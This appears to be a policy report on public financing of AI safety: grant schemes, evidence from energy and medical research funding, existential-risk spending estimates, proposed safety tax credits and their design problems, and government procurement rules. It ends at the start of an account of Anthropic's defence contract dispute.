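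In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, and it has used part of its research programme to join the Alignment Project, the British scheme. According to Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, the scheme chose projects from four Canadian researchers, and the Canadian programme funded Amii's two. Joining lets a smaller country support its own researchers without organising a separate competition. Australia's AI safety institute has also joined the coalition.

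In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on protecting AI from deliberate deception and on mathematical guarantees of what a system can do. Both agencies depend on annual budgets. The administration plans to cut federal research spending for 2027, which can deter universities from hiring even if Congress later rejects the cut. Congress makes the final decision, and it refused most of the deep cut the administration wanted for the NSF in 2026.

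The European Union's general research programme funds work on "trustworthy AI", a label that covers privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic risk. In 2025 the EU also sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on risks from general-purpose models, mainly to help its AI Office assess them. Singapore put S$50 million into the research centre that later became its AI safety institute. Japan and South Korea founded institutes in 2024 that concentrate on testing and guidance. Chinese public funding is especially hard to count, because much of it passes through universities and state-backed laboratories with broader purposes.

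These sums cover different periods and different definitions of safety, so a total would mean little. Most of the named programmes are worth tens of millions of pounds over several years. Anthropic spent similar amounts on ordinary computing long ago, and a single large training run can cost more.

### What research grants have changed in other fields

The Alignment Project's first grants are too recent to have had much effect, but economists have studied older programmes in energy and medicine. The main difficulty in these studies is that funders pick promising applicants, who might have done well without a grant. Simply comparing winners and losers would therefore overstate the grant's effect.

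*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) measured the effect of research grants on small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many received grants. The paper compared firms just above the cut-off with similar firms just below it, which received no grant. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, from about 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. Later grants of about $1 million had much less effect.

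The early grants seem to have worked because firms used them to build and test prototypes, and they helped most where firms were short of money. This suggests that a safety funder should pay for the step from paper to prototype, where a small grant may do more than a large one later. Wealthy AI laboratories, however, are very different from the firms that benefited most.

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) examines how US Department of Energy research grants affected patenting by non-recipients. Only some American states add their own money to federal grants, so comparable research received different amounts for reasons unrelated to its quality. For every patent the recipients produced, others produced about three more because of knowledge spillovers. About 40% of these spillovers occurred outside the United States, which would be an advantage for safety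 research.

Medical research shows a similar pattern where the funder and user are further apart. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used quirks in the US National Institutes of Health's rules that gave similar proposals different funding depending on the disease they addressed. An extra $10 million of public research funding produced about 2.7 additional patents by private companies. This net increase is evidence against complete crowding out.

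All three studies rely at least partly on patents, which record inventions, not their use. A drug company that patents a molecule hopes to sell it, but an AI developer may have no such reason to deploy a safety method that its customers never notice. The studies are therefore good evidence that grants for safety research would produce more methods, but much weaker evidence that developers would use them.

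The institute could eventually apply Howell's approach to its own programme, which has 60 winners and 41 unsuccessful shortlisted applicants. It could compare what the lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers go on to publish, and whether any developer uses that work. The sample is small, so only a large effect would be detectable.

### Would AI companies pay for the research anyway?

The leading laboratories have far more money than any of these programmes. They employ many of the best safety researchers, and Anthropic developed both its weapons filter and the much cheaper later version itself. A sceptic could reasonably expect public grants to pay for work that the companies would soon have done anyway.

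The objection is persuasive for research that improves a company's own product or that the company needs to release its next model, but weaker for research that might show its whole approach to be mistaken. OpenAI made this point when it gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (£5.6 million). It said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", including research that would matter if today's main methods stopped working as models grow.

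OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund. The coalition also includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. The companies' participation is evidence that they see some value in the work but would rather share the cost than pay it alone, as the theory of knowledge spillovers predicts. A government that organises a joint fund may attract private money that no single company would have spent on its own.

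Companies might also be giving to the fund instead of hiring more safety researchers themselves. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies don't publish comparable accounts of their safety spending. A company that pays for outside research might influence it. OpenAI said its money would not affect how the institute selects projects, but a fund that depends on a few developers may hesitate to support work that embarrasses them, particularly if it hopes they will contribute again.

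A government can reduce waste by funding recipients who have few other sources of money. The Challenge Fund was open only to academic institutions and non-profit organisations, and it asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants can easily promise that, so the eligibility restriction probably reduces waste more than the requirement does. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes an earlier scheme of the institute's that also funded independent work, with up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

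### How much is worth spending

Economists' estimates of the right level of spending are very large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one death. By that standard, removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost by paying 5 to 10% of their income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

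To decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, a government needs to know both the value of removing the risk and how much of it the money would remove. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after about a decade. It also assumes that half of that risk cannot be prevented, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the remainder. On these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. Both figures are calculated without placing any value on future generations.

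The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the assumptions. Spending one year of GDP over the decade would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending would cost $85,000 per person. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of a life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods. This makes the benefit look ten times larger than it is.

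With matching units, Jones's equation gives recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, 8.3% if it is 5%, and zero at his baseline risk of 1%. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes, as he did in the draft, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, though the question was not limited to the next decade. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

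The assumption about effectiveness matters just as much, and no data supports it. On Jones's curve, the first million pounds is hardly more useful than the thousandth million. But a sensible funder supports the best projects first, so a small budget could achieve far more per pound than the curve implies.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions. It calculates what share of its consumption humanity would give up, every year forever, to be certain of surviving. In the paper's main example, humanity would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. It would give up about 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later.

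For an immediate risk, their equations reduce to a short formula for the share:

1 − e^(−p(ln C + g/ρ))

Here p is the chance of extinction, C is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, g is the economy's growth rate under safe AI, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. In the main example, g is 30% and ρ is 3%, so g/ρ is 10. The published results imply that ln C is about 10.8, so today's consumption is roughly 47,000 times the survival minimum.

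Both terms raise the figure. The first makes life today extremely valuable, because the assumed minimum is so low. The second adds a future in which the economy grows by 30% a year, which extinction would destroy. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the share would fall from 87.5% to 75%. If growth were also only 5%, it would fall to 43%. These shares are still very large, and Growiec and Prettner consider even their own example cautious, because it assumes lower risk aversion than most empirical studies find. With higher risk aversion, people would give up almost everything or prefer not to build such AI at all.

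Their result is the most that complete safety would be worth. It does not measure what an extra pound of research funding would achieve, because the formula does not include research. Similarly, someone might pay most of their income for a certain cure but refuse to pay for a treatment with a one-in-a-million chance of working.

Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have surely risen since. The Alignment Project's £27 million is less than 0.001% of Britain's GDP of roughly £3 trillion.

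If each of Britain's 69 million people is valued at $10 million, their lives are worth $690 trillion, so a £27 million fund (about $36 million) would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by one in 19 million. But nobody could detect such a small change, so the same calculation could be used to defend a fund that achieved nothing. The value of the lives at stake justifies looking for good projects, but the funder still needs other evidence that it has found them.

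The number of good projects also limits how quickly spending can grow. At the average grant size, funding the 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted but rejected would have cost about £18 million more, and funding all 800 applicants about £360 million. By comparison, 1% of British GDP is about £30 billion. A government could probably double or triple its grant spending without a serious loss of quality. To spend billions, it would have to train many more researchers first or put most of the money into computing.

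## Tax credits and other payments for adopting safety methods

Officials choose which projects receive research grants, whereas a tax credit lets companies choose their own projects within rules the government sets. Any developer can subtract part of its spending on qualifying activities from its tax bill, so a 25% credit on $40 million of spending saves it $10 million. A credit can therefore support safety researchers at AI companies, who could not apply to a fund reserved for universities and non-profits.

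In *Racing to Safety*, the American law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a tax incentive for AI safety research. They argue that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on making their systems more powerful for every dollar they spend on safety. They expect little help from regulation, because the US government sees AI as a race with China and does not want to burden only American companies. In their view, a tax incentive could make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

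### A research credit, a buyer's credit and recapture

The proposal starts with a credit for safety research. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, says qualifying spending would include training staff in secure design, testing systems against attackers, and research on making models behave as intended and on explaining how they reach decisions. Because there is no agreed measure of safety, the draft would begin with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine them over time.

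Arbel writes in the essay *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that the aim of a tax credit for leading AI developers, which already have plenty of money, is to change where their next dollar goes. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but left the team with 1 to 2%. A credit would make safety research cheaper for a manager deciding who gets the next batch of chips.

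The example also shows that a credit might have little effect. A company that gave its safety team a tenth or less of the chips it had promised presumably had much more profitable uses for them. A 25% discount changes the decision only if safety research was already close to being worthwhile to the company.

A research credit also doesn't pay anyone to run a finished method. The buyer's credit, which Arbel calls an "AI Safety Usage Credit", is meant to do that. Businesses and individuals would pay less tax if they bought AI services with a safety certificate, and Arbel suggests 10% of the price per token as an example. To earn the certificate, a system might have to resist attacks, block misuse and allow outsiders to interpret its reasoning. Certifiers would update the requirements once or twice a year. If they checked that a developer's filter was still running, the credit would cover the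 recurring cost of running it, which research funding leaves out.

Under the remaining part, recapture, the government takes back tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe and spends the money on public safety work. The 2025 draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties. According to Narotzki, these would have applied, for example, to developers that deployed systems likely to harm critical infrastructure.

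Recapture on its own is a weak deterrent, because a developer can lose only what it has received. If a developer has claimed $10 million and has a 5% chance of a serious failure, its expected loss from recapture is $500,000, while a competitor that never claimed the credit would lose nothing this way. The developers with the most dangerous systems therefore have a reason not to take part, and those that do take part have a reason to keep quiet about accidents.

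Eyal-Cohen has since extended the idea to tax incentives for innovation in general. Harpaz (2026), in *SSRN Review Roundup*, describes her model bill, which would make these incentives depend on a company's environmental, social and governance record. The bill sets out a measured and predictable form of recapture. Predictability matters because a company that cannot tell when it will have to repay a credit will value it less.

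### Foreign suppliers

A research credit helps only companies that pay tax in the country that offers it, but a buyer's credit can influence suppliers anywhere. Suppose a certified American service and an uncertified Chinese one both charge $10 per million tokens. With a 10% credit, an American business pays $9 for the American service. The Chinese supplier must match that price or get certified. If it sells $200 million of services a year to American businesses, matching the price would cost it $20 million, so it would do better to get certified if that costs less. If it sells only $10 million, certification is worth at most $1 million to it.

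Arbel cites energy efficiency as a precedent. He says Korean appliance makers, Japanese car companies and Chinese solar manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American tax advantages. He gives no data, and the effect of the tax advantages is hard to separate from that of the mandatory efficiency standards that foreign manufacturers also had to meet.

A refrigerator manufacturer may find it cheaper to build one efficient design for every country, but an AI company can switch on a filter only for American customers. Safety training would probably spread further than filters, since a company would need a reason to maintain a separate, less safe model. A buyer's credit also does little for models that anyone can download, because a business that runs one on its own computers pays the developer nothing. Congress would also have to accept that the credit would reward some purchases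 from Chinese companies, which may be hard to reconcile with the idea of a race with China.

### The orphan drug credit

The main precedent for the research credit is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Regulators had approved only 36 such drugs by 1982. The Act gave companies a tax credit for 50% of the cost of clinical trials. They could deduct the other half from their taxable income, which brought the total tax relief to about 70% of the cost, according to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, a narrative review. The Act also protected each approved drug for seven years from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease.

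Companies barely responded at first, because they had to show that a drug would be unprofitable. In 1984 Congress replaced this test with a simple limit of 200,000 American patients. An AI safety credit might likewise fail if developers had to prove that they would not have done the work anyway.

Approvals rose from about two a year before the Act to hundreds in total over the next four decades, according to *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*. But drug research was growing in general, so *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 that were slightly too common to qualify. Yin took both groups from a list of long-recognised diseases, so companies could not affect the comparison by defining new ones. He then counted the clinical trials that began each year from 1981 to 1994. The Act increased new trials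 for rare diseases by 68% relative to the trend for the more common ones.

This is good evidence that the Act changed what companies did. New trials rose by 182% in the first three years, but the effect then fell by more than half. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, most of the increase seems to have come from companies testing drugs they had previously shelved. For diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, the effect lasted, falling by only about 30%.

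In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), Yin explains that a tax credit makes research cheaper but doesn't change the revenue from the finished product, so it achieves less where there is little revenue to earn. A weapons filter that customers never notice offers even less revenue than a drug for a very rare disease, which a company can at least sell to a few patients. If AI developers responded as drug companies do, a research credit would lead them to finish some shelved safety projects, but its lasting effect would be mainly on methods that also improve the product.

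Yin's estimate covers the whole Act, though he thinks its protection from competitors did little for the many drugs that already had patents. Congress later cut the credit to 25%, starting in 2018, which made it possible to test the credit separately. BioCentury's *Not so bad* reported that drug developers and policy scholars expected little effect because stronger incentives remained. A patient advocate writing in MM&M was more worried, citing a 2015 estimate that research spending would fall by 33% without the credit. A master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang 2022), found that the number of drugs in development fell relative to a comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant and the sample was small, so it remains unclear how much the credit itself contributed.

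Critics of the credit have mostly objected to what it pays for. A company could divide a common disease into narrow types, each with few enough patients to count as rare. In *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (2009), Yin estimated that half of the research response to the Act went to these narrow types. Some of the drugs were better suited to particular patients, and only 10% of this research would have happened without the Act. But Yin found in an earlier draft that doctors prescribed the drugs much more often than the size of the approved patient group would suggest. An AI developer might similarly relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

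The practice continued after the 1990s. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) reports that the number of designated orphan drugs had roughly doubled in a decade, and that more of them targeted subsets of common diseases. A 2021 House bill would have denied the credit to drugs already approved for another use, according to NCBIO's *What happened with the Orphan Drug Tax Credit* (2021).

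The cost of the orphan drug tax credit also grew. A grant fund has a fixed budget, but every company that meets the conditions can claim a tax credit. Brennan (2017) reported in *House and Senate Pass Tax Overhaul* that inflation-adjusted claims rose from about $280 million in 2005 to $1.5 billion in 2014. Congress expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years by halving the rate. Tu, a critic quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), asks why companies should get special advantages for orphan drugs that earn them as much as other drugs do.

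The strongest defence is that the drugs save lives. Lichtenberg, an economist quoted by the Pacific Research Institute (2017), estimated that the first 216 orphan drugs approved under the Act would eventually prevent about 108,000 deaths. He based this on a slowdown in deaths from rare diseases relative to other diseases, but the slowdown could also have had other causes. Supporters of an AI safety credit could not produce a comparable figure.

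### Model makers or their customers

A single drug company does most of the work that the orphan drug tax credit pays for. AI safety work involves several companies, because firms that build products on a model often train it further, so a government has to decide which of them to pay. In Tsoy's economic model of one supplier and several competing firms, that decision depends on whether the competing firms already invest in safety themselves.

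Consider travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each agency can buy examples of good answers and train its chatbot on them. If N is the total amount of safety data behind the chatbot, accidents add b/N^β to the agency's costs for each unit it sells. b is the size of the problem when there is very little data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. An agency buys data until the next example costs as much as it saves:

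N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

λ is the price of one example, and A measures how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise.

If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. A subsidy that pays half the price of the data halves λ, so N rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59%. Accident costs then fall by about 21%, because they are inversely proportional to the square root of N. A 25% subsidy raises N by about 21% and cuts accident costs by about 9%.

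A subsidy to the supplier may have no effect on safety. Suppose each agency wants the equivalent of 100 examples. The supplier's own training provides 40, and the agency buys the other 60. If a modest subsidy persuades the supplier to provide 50, each agency buys only 50, and the chatbots are as safe as before. The subsidy does save the industry some effort, because the supplier trains the model once for everybody. But to make the chatbots safer, the government would have to pay the agencies, or pay the supplier enough to provide more than 100 by itself.

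The conclusion reverses if the agencies buy no safety data of their own. In that case, subsidizing the supplier makes every chatbot safer, while a small subsidy to the agencies may have no effect. Tsoy adds that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

Tsoy's model covers only common errors that cost the agencies money and excludes catastrophic risk. This matters because a partial subsidy multiplies what companies would do out of self-interest, so it adds least where they bear the least of the accident costs. Under the formula, an agency that bore only 1% of the accident costs would buy about 5% as much safety data as one that bore all of them, and a 50% subsidy would raise that to about 7%. Rare disasters may not follow the formula, but a government that wants to prevent them should expect to pay nearly the full cost of the safety method.

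### Suppliers that raise their prices

If the government pays the customer, the supplier can take some of the money by charging more. Suppose a certified service costs $10 and its buyers receive a 10% credit. If the supplier raises its price to $11.11, customers still pay $10 after the credit, and the supplier keeps the entire subsidy.

A safety credit is partly intended to raise the price the supplier receives, as a reward for getting certified. But if the certificate requires a filter that adds 1% to computing costs, the supplier receives far more than it needs. Competition between several certified suppliers would bring the price back down, but a single certified supplier could keep most of the gain. A percentage credit also costs the government more when the price rises, unlike a fixed payment of $1 per million tokens.

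A supplier may even raise its price by more than the subsidy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled a developer that licenses its model to another firm, which adapts it for its own users. Because the developer knows that a competitor will arrive later, it may charge a low fee at first so that the firm uses the model heavily, learns to work with it and stays. The developer also decides how much technical information to share. Sharing more makes its model easier to adapt, but the firm can reuse some of that information with the competitor's model.

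A subsidy for using the model increases use, and the developer earns more from that extra use if it charges a high fee. In some cases, this leads the developer to switch from a low fee to a high one. In an example by Xu and colleagues, the developer raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 per use when the government pays the firm a subsidy of 0.5 per use, so the firm pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8 without it. The developer also shares less information, which makes the model more expensive to adapt, and both the firm and its users are worse off.

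The result depends on certain conditions. If the developer was already charging the high fee and restricting information, a small subsidy can persuade it to share everything, which benefits both developers, the firm, and its users, before counting the cost to taxpayers. The developer in the model can also choose between only two fees, so it cannot make a small change. The model covers subsidies for using AI and does not address safety.

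Better evidence for the general problem comes from outside AI. Xu and colleagues cite a study of American housing vouchers, which found that a general increase in the vouchers' value raised rents but hardly improved tenants' homes. Government vouchers for companies' safety tests might similarly raise prices, because there are few qualified testers and they could charge more. Another study they cite found that subsidised fertiliser in Malawi partly replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought at full price.

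### Paying for all spending or only the increase

The same replacement occurs in Tsoy's model. When the government pays half of everything, the agency buys 59% more safety data but spends about a fifth less of its own money. The government can avoid this by paying only for data above the amount that the agency would have bought anyway. The table shows what happens to an agency that would buy 100 examples at a price of 1 each without a subsidy:

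| Subsidy | Examples bought | Cost to agency | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Half of all spending | 159 | 79 | 79 |
| Half of spending above 100 | 159 | 129 | 29 |

The agency buys the same amount under both subsidies, because each halves the price of the next example. Paying only for the increase costs the government much less.

The government doesn't know what a company would have spent without the credit. It can use the previous year's spending as a baseline instead, but this weakens the incentive to spend more. Suppose a 25% credit applies to any increase over the previous year. A developer that spends an extra $1 million on safety receives $250,000 now, but its baseline for next year also rises by $1 million, which reduces next year's credit by $250,000. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, getting the $250,000 a year early is worth only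 about $23,000. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it soon becomes outdated in an industry that grows as quickly as AI.

The existing American research credit uses both approaches. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, it pays up to 20% of research spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method whose base is half of a company's average research spending over the previous three years. Under the simplified method, an extra dollar of research earns 14 cents at once but reduces later credits by about 7 cents in total, so the company keeps about half of the incentive.

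*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, including security, alignment and fairness. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its findings, unless publication would be dangerous, and maintain a public risk-management policy. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and require Congress to review it.

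The proposal also requires a developer to spend more than it did the year before. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which explains how the group's credit would work, applies the 25% to all qualifying spending, not just the increase. Together, these rules would favor companies that bunch their spending over those that fund research steadily. A developer that spent $40 million every year would receive nothing, while one that alternated between $20 million and $60 million would spend the same in total and collect $15 million every second year.

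### Developers without taxable profit

A tax credit normally reduces the tax a company owes, so a developer that owes no tax gets nothing from it that year. This could exclude many AI companies, because they spend heavily on staff and computing before they earn much. Since July 2025, American companies have also been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years, which reduces their taxable profit and leaves even less tax for a credit to offset.

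Companies can often save an unused credit for later years, as with the orphan drug credit. But a $10 million credit that a developer can't use for five years is worth only about $6.2 million today if the developer could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money. It is worth even less if the developer may fail before it makes a profit. Large, profitable companies such as Google and Microsoft could use the same credit immediately, so a non-refundable credit favours them over start-ups and independent laboratories.

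If a refundable credit exceeds a company's tax, the government pays the company the difference in cash. Haykel suggests either refundable credits for developers that operate at a loss or credits that they can sell to other companies. When a developer sells a credit, part of the subsidy usually goes to the buyer. If a $10 million credit sells for $9 million, the government loses $10 million in tax and the buyer keeps $1 million. Refunds avoid that loss but make false claims more attractive, because a company can collect them without making a profit. The existing research credit has a narrower solution, which lets small start-ups use it against payroll taxes.

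The definition of a credit can matter even more than these rules. In Haykel's example, a developer with $1 billion of profit and $40 million of qualifying research receives a 25% credit, or $10 million. But Haykel treats the $10 million as tax-exempt income, which saves the developer $2.1 million at the US federal corporate rate of 21%, or about 5% of its research spending. A true 25% credit, subtracted directly from the tax owed, would save it the full $10 million.

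### What governments pay for now

No country appears to have a tax credit specifically for AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Republicans to include its proposed credit in the 2025 budget package (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025), but the law Congress passed that July did not contain it. AI companies can claim the general US research credit for qualifying safety research, but they receive the same rate for research that makes their models more powerful, so the credit gives them no reason to move researchers to safety.

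Several governments subsidise AI without requiring that the support be used for safety. Xu and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Factories, which give companies access to public supercomputers, and similar support for computing in Japan. These programmes reduce the cost of everything a developer does with the computing, including safety work.

Safety-related payments mostly support testing. In 2025 the British government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for developing better ways to check AI systems. That year, Singapore ran a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. Both programs could help create the independent testers that a buyer's credit would need, but neither pays developers for each month they keep a safeguard running.

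## Procurement, advance purchase commitments and prizes

Governments also influence AI safety as customers. They buy AI systems for their own departments and can refuse any that lack a particular safety method. They can also promise to buy a method that nobody has developed yet, or offer a prize for developing it.

### How one buyer's rule affects other customers

Suppose meeting a safety standard costs a developer $30 million once and very little afterwards. Private customers would pay only $10 million more for a system that meets it, so the developer doesn't do the work. Then a government whose contract earns the developer $40 million in profit announces that it will buy only systems that meet the standard. The developer does the work to keep the contract. It can then offer the safer system to private customers at almost no extra cost, though they would not have paid enough to cover the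 work themselves.

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested for a similar effect in buildings. Between 2001 and 2008, some Californian cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme run by a non-profit. The rules did not apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel drew on data from 735 cities to compare 26 that had adopted such a rule with 180 that had not. They matched the cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of enthusiasm for the environment.

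For each year that a rule had been in force, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for certification than developers in the matched cities, or nearly 30% of the average eight-year total of 7.4. The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam also rose by about nine a year. In neighbouring cities that had no rule, private registrations rose by 0.15 a year, or 12% of their average total. Officials in cities with a rule might also have given green private buildings faster permits, but that would not explain the increase in neighbouring cities.

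The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after they adopted a rule. The effect on private registrations is still positive but remains statistically significant only in the neighbouring cities. Professionals there had also begun to qualify at a faster rate before the rules took effect, perhaps because public debate about a rule alerted them to the coming demand.

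Simcoe and Toffel also investigated why the rules worked. The effect was no larger in cities with greener voters, which suggests the rules did not work by making people more aware of LEED. It was also no larger in small cities, where there is less competition, which suggests they did not work by making suppliers cut their prices. Most likely, developers were waiting for architects who knew the standard, and architects were waiting for clients who wanted it, until the city guaranteed demand for it.

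Testing firms are reluctant to train staff before AI developers ask for independent tests, and developers cannot commission tests from firms that have no staff. If a government required independent tests of every AI system it bought, both might invest with more confidence.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys little or where customers gain no direct benefit. American governments accounted for 26% of spending on building maintenance and repair, and certified buildings earn 3 to 5% more in rent. An AI developer earns no comparable return from adding a weapons filter. A fixed threshold can also do harm if suppliers who would have exceeded it do only enough to meet it. The study did not measure whether the extra certified buildings used less energy.

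### What governments require of AI suppliers

In the United States, the White House budget office sets the main AI rules for civilian agencies. An April 2025 memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output largely determines who receives a benefit. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. A companion memorandum on purchasing directs agencies to write the necessary terms into their contracts. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

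A third memorandum, from December 2025, requires suppliers of language models to provide basic documents, such as a description of the model and a policy on acceptable uses. It mainly aims to keep what the administration regards as ideological bias out of the models agencies buy. The three memoranda mainly protect agencies and the people they make decisions about. None requires a weapons filter or a test of whether a model would help someone attack a power grid.

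American rules on computer security are more demanding. A company that sells cloud services to federal agencies generally needs authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, which involves hundreds of security controls and an assessment. Many agencies can rely on the same authorisation, so the supplier can spread the fixed cost over many contracts. A similar authorisation for safety methods would also lower the cost per sale.

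The UK relies more on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, advises officials to keep meaningful human control over AI systems and to involve commercial specialists early in a purchase. Central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. Under the Procurement Act 2023, buyers choose the "most advantageous" bid, which need not be the cheapest, so departments can give weight to safety but do not have to.

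The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, whether the customer is public or private, but legislators have postponed these duties. In the meantime, public buyers can use model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, that impose similar requirements on suppliers. The clauses are voluntary, and they too deal mostly with harm to the people affected by a particular system.

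### Favouring interpretable systems

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model and why it produces a given answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies buying AI for high-stakes work should prefer systems that people can understand better, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

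Suppose an agency receives a bid of $10 million for an opaque system and $11 million for a more interpretable one. If it values the extra risk of the opaque system at $2 million, it treats that bid as $12 million and buys the interpretable system. The agency pays $1 million more than the lower bid, and every supplier learns that interpretability can win a contract. Counting risk in this way also rewards suppliers for further improvement, which a minimum standard does not.

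The $2 million figure is difficult to choose. The memo accepts that the preference would need a ranking of systems and that defining one is currently hard. It suggests that the government develop standard measures, but acknowledges that this may be premature. The amount of interpretability research a developer does is a poor basis for ranking, because a company can publish many good papers and still sell a model that nobody understands. For now, an agency could ask a narrower question, such as whether a supplier can explain a particular set of errors, and give the answer modest weight.

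An agency that relies on a system for intelligence work has its own reasons to want to know when the system will fail. Its officials would therefore be less likely to treat the preference as a burden and look for ways round it than they would with a requirement for a weapons filter.

### How much of the market governments buy

Government agency contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The federal ban described below may have lowered this share, but even the company's largest known defence contract was worth at most $100 million a year. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be 0.2%. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their products to federal agencies for just $1.

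A government that buys 1% of a developer's output has some influence over whether the developer adopts safety methods with a fixed cost, but very little over methods that cost money on every query. Consider a developer with $50 billion in revenue and $25 billion in computing costs. The government buys $500 million of its output, on which the developer makes $200 million in profit. A safety evaluation that costs $50 million a year is worth doing to keep that business. A filter that adds 1% to the company's total computing costs would cost $250 million, so the developer would rather lose the contract.

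The supplier could avoid this loss by running the filter only for the government, at a cost of $2.5 million. A builder whose architect has learned to design efficient offices will probably use the same skills for other clients, but software is easy to divide into versions. Anthropic already sells the American government a separate range of models, Claude Gov, which in some ways has fewer safeguards than the commercial product. A purchasing rule meant to protect the public would therefore have to cover what the supplier sells to everyone. Suppliers would resist such a rule much more than one that covered only the government's version.

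Governments could influence more of the market by pooling their purchases, or by also requiring their contractors to use only certified AI systems on government work. A defence ministry may spend little on AI directly, while the companies that build its aircraft and write its software spend far more. The American government recently tried to use its contractors in this way against Anthropic, with the opposite aim.

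### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

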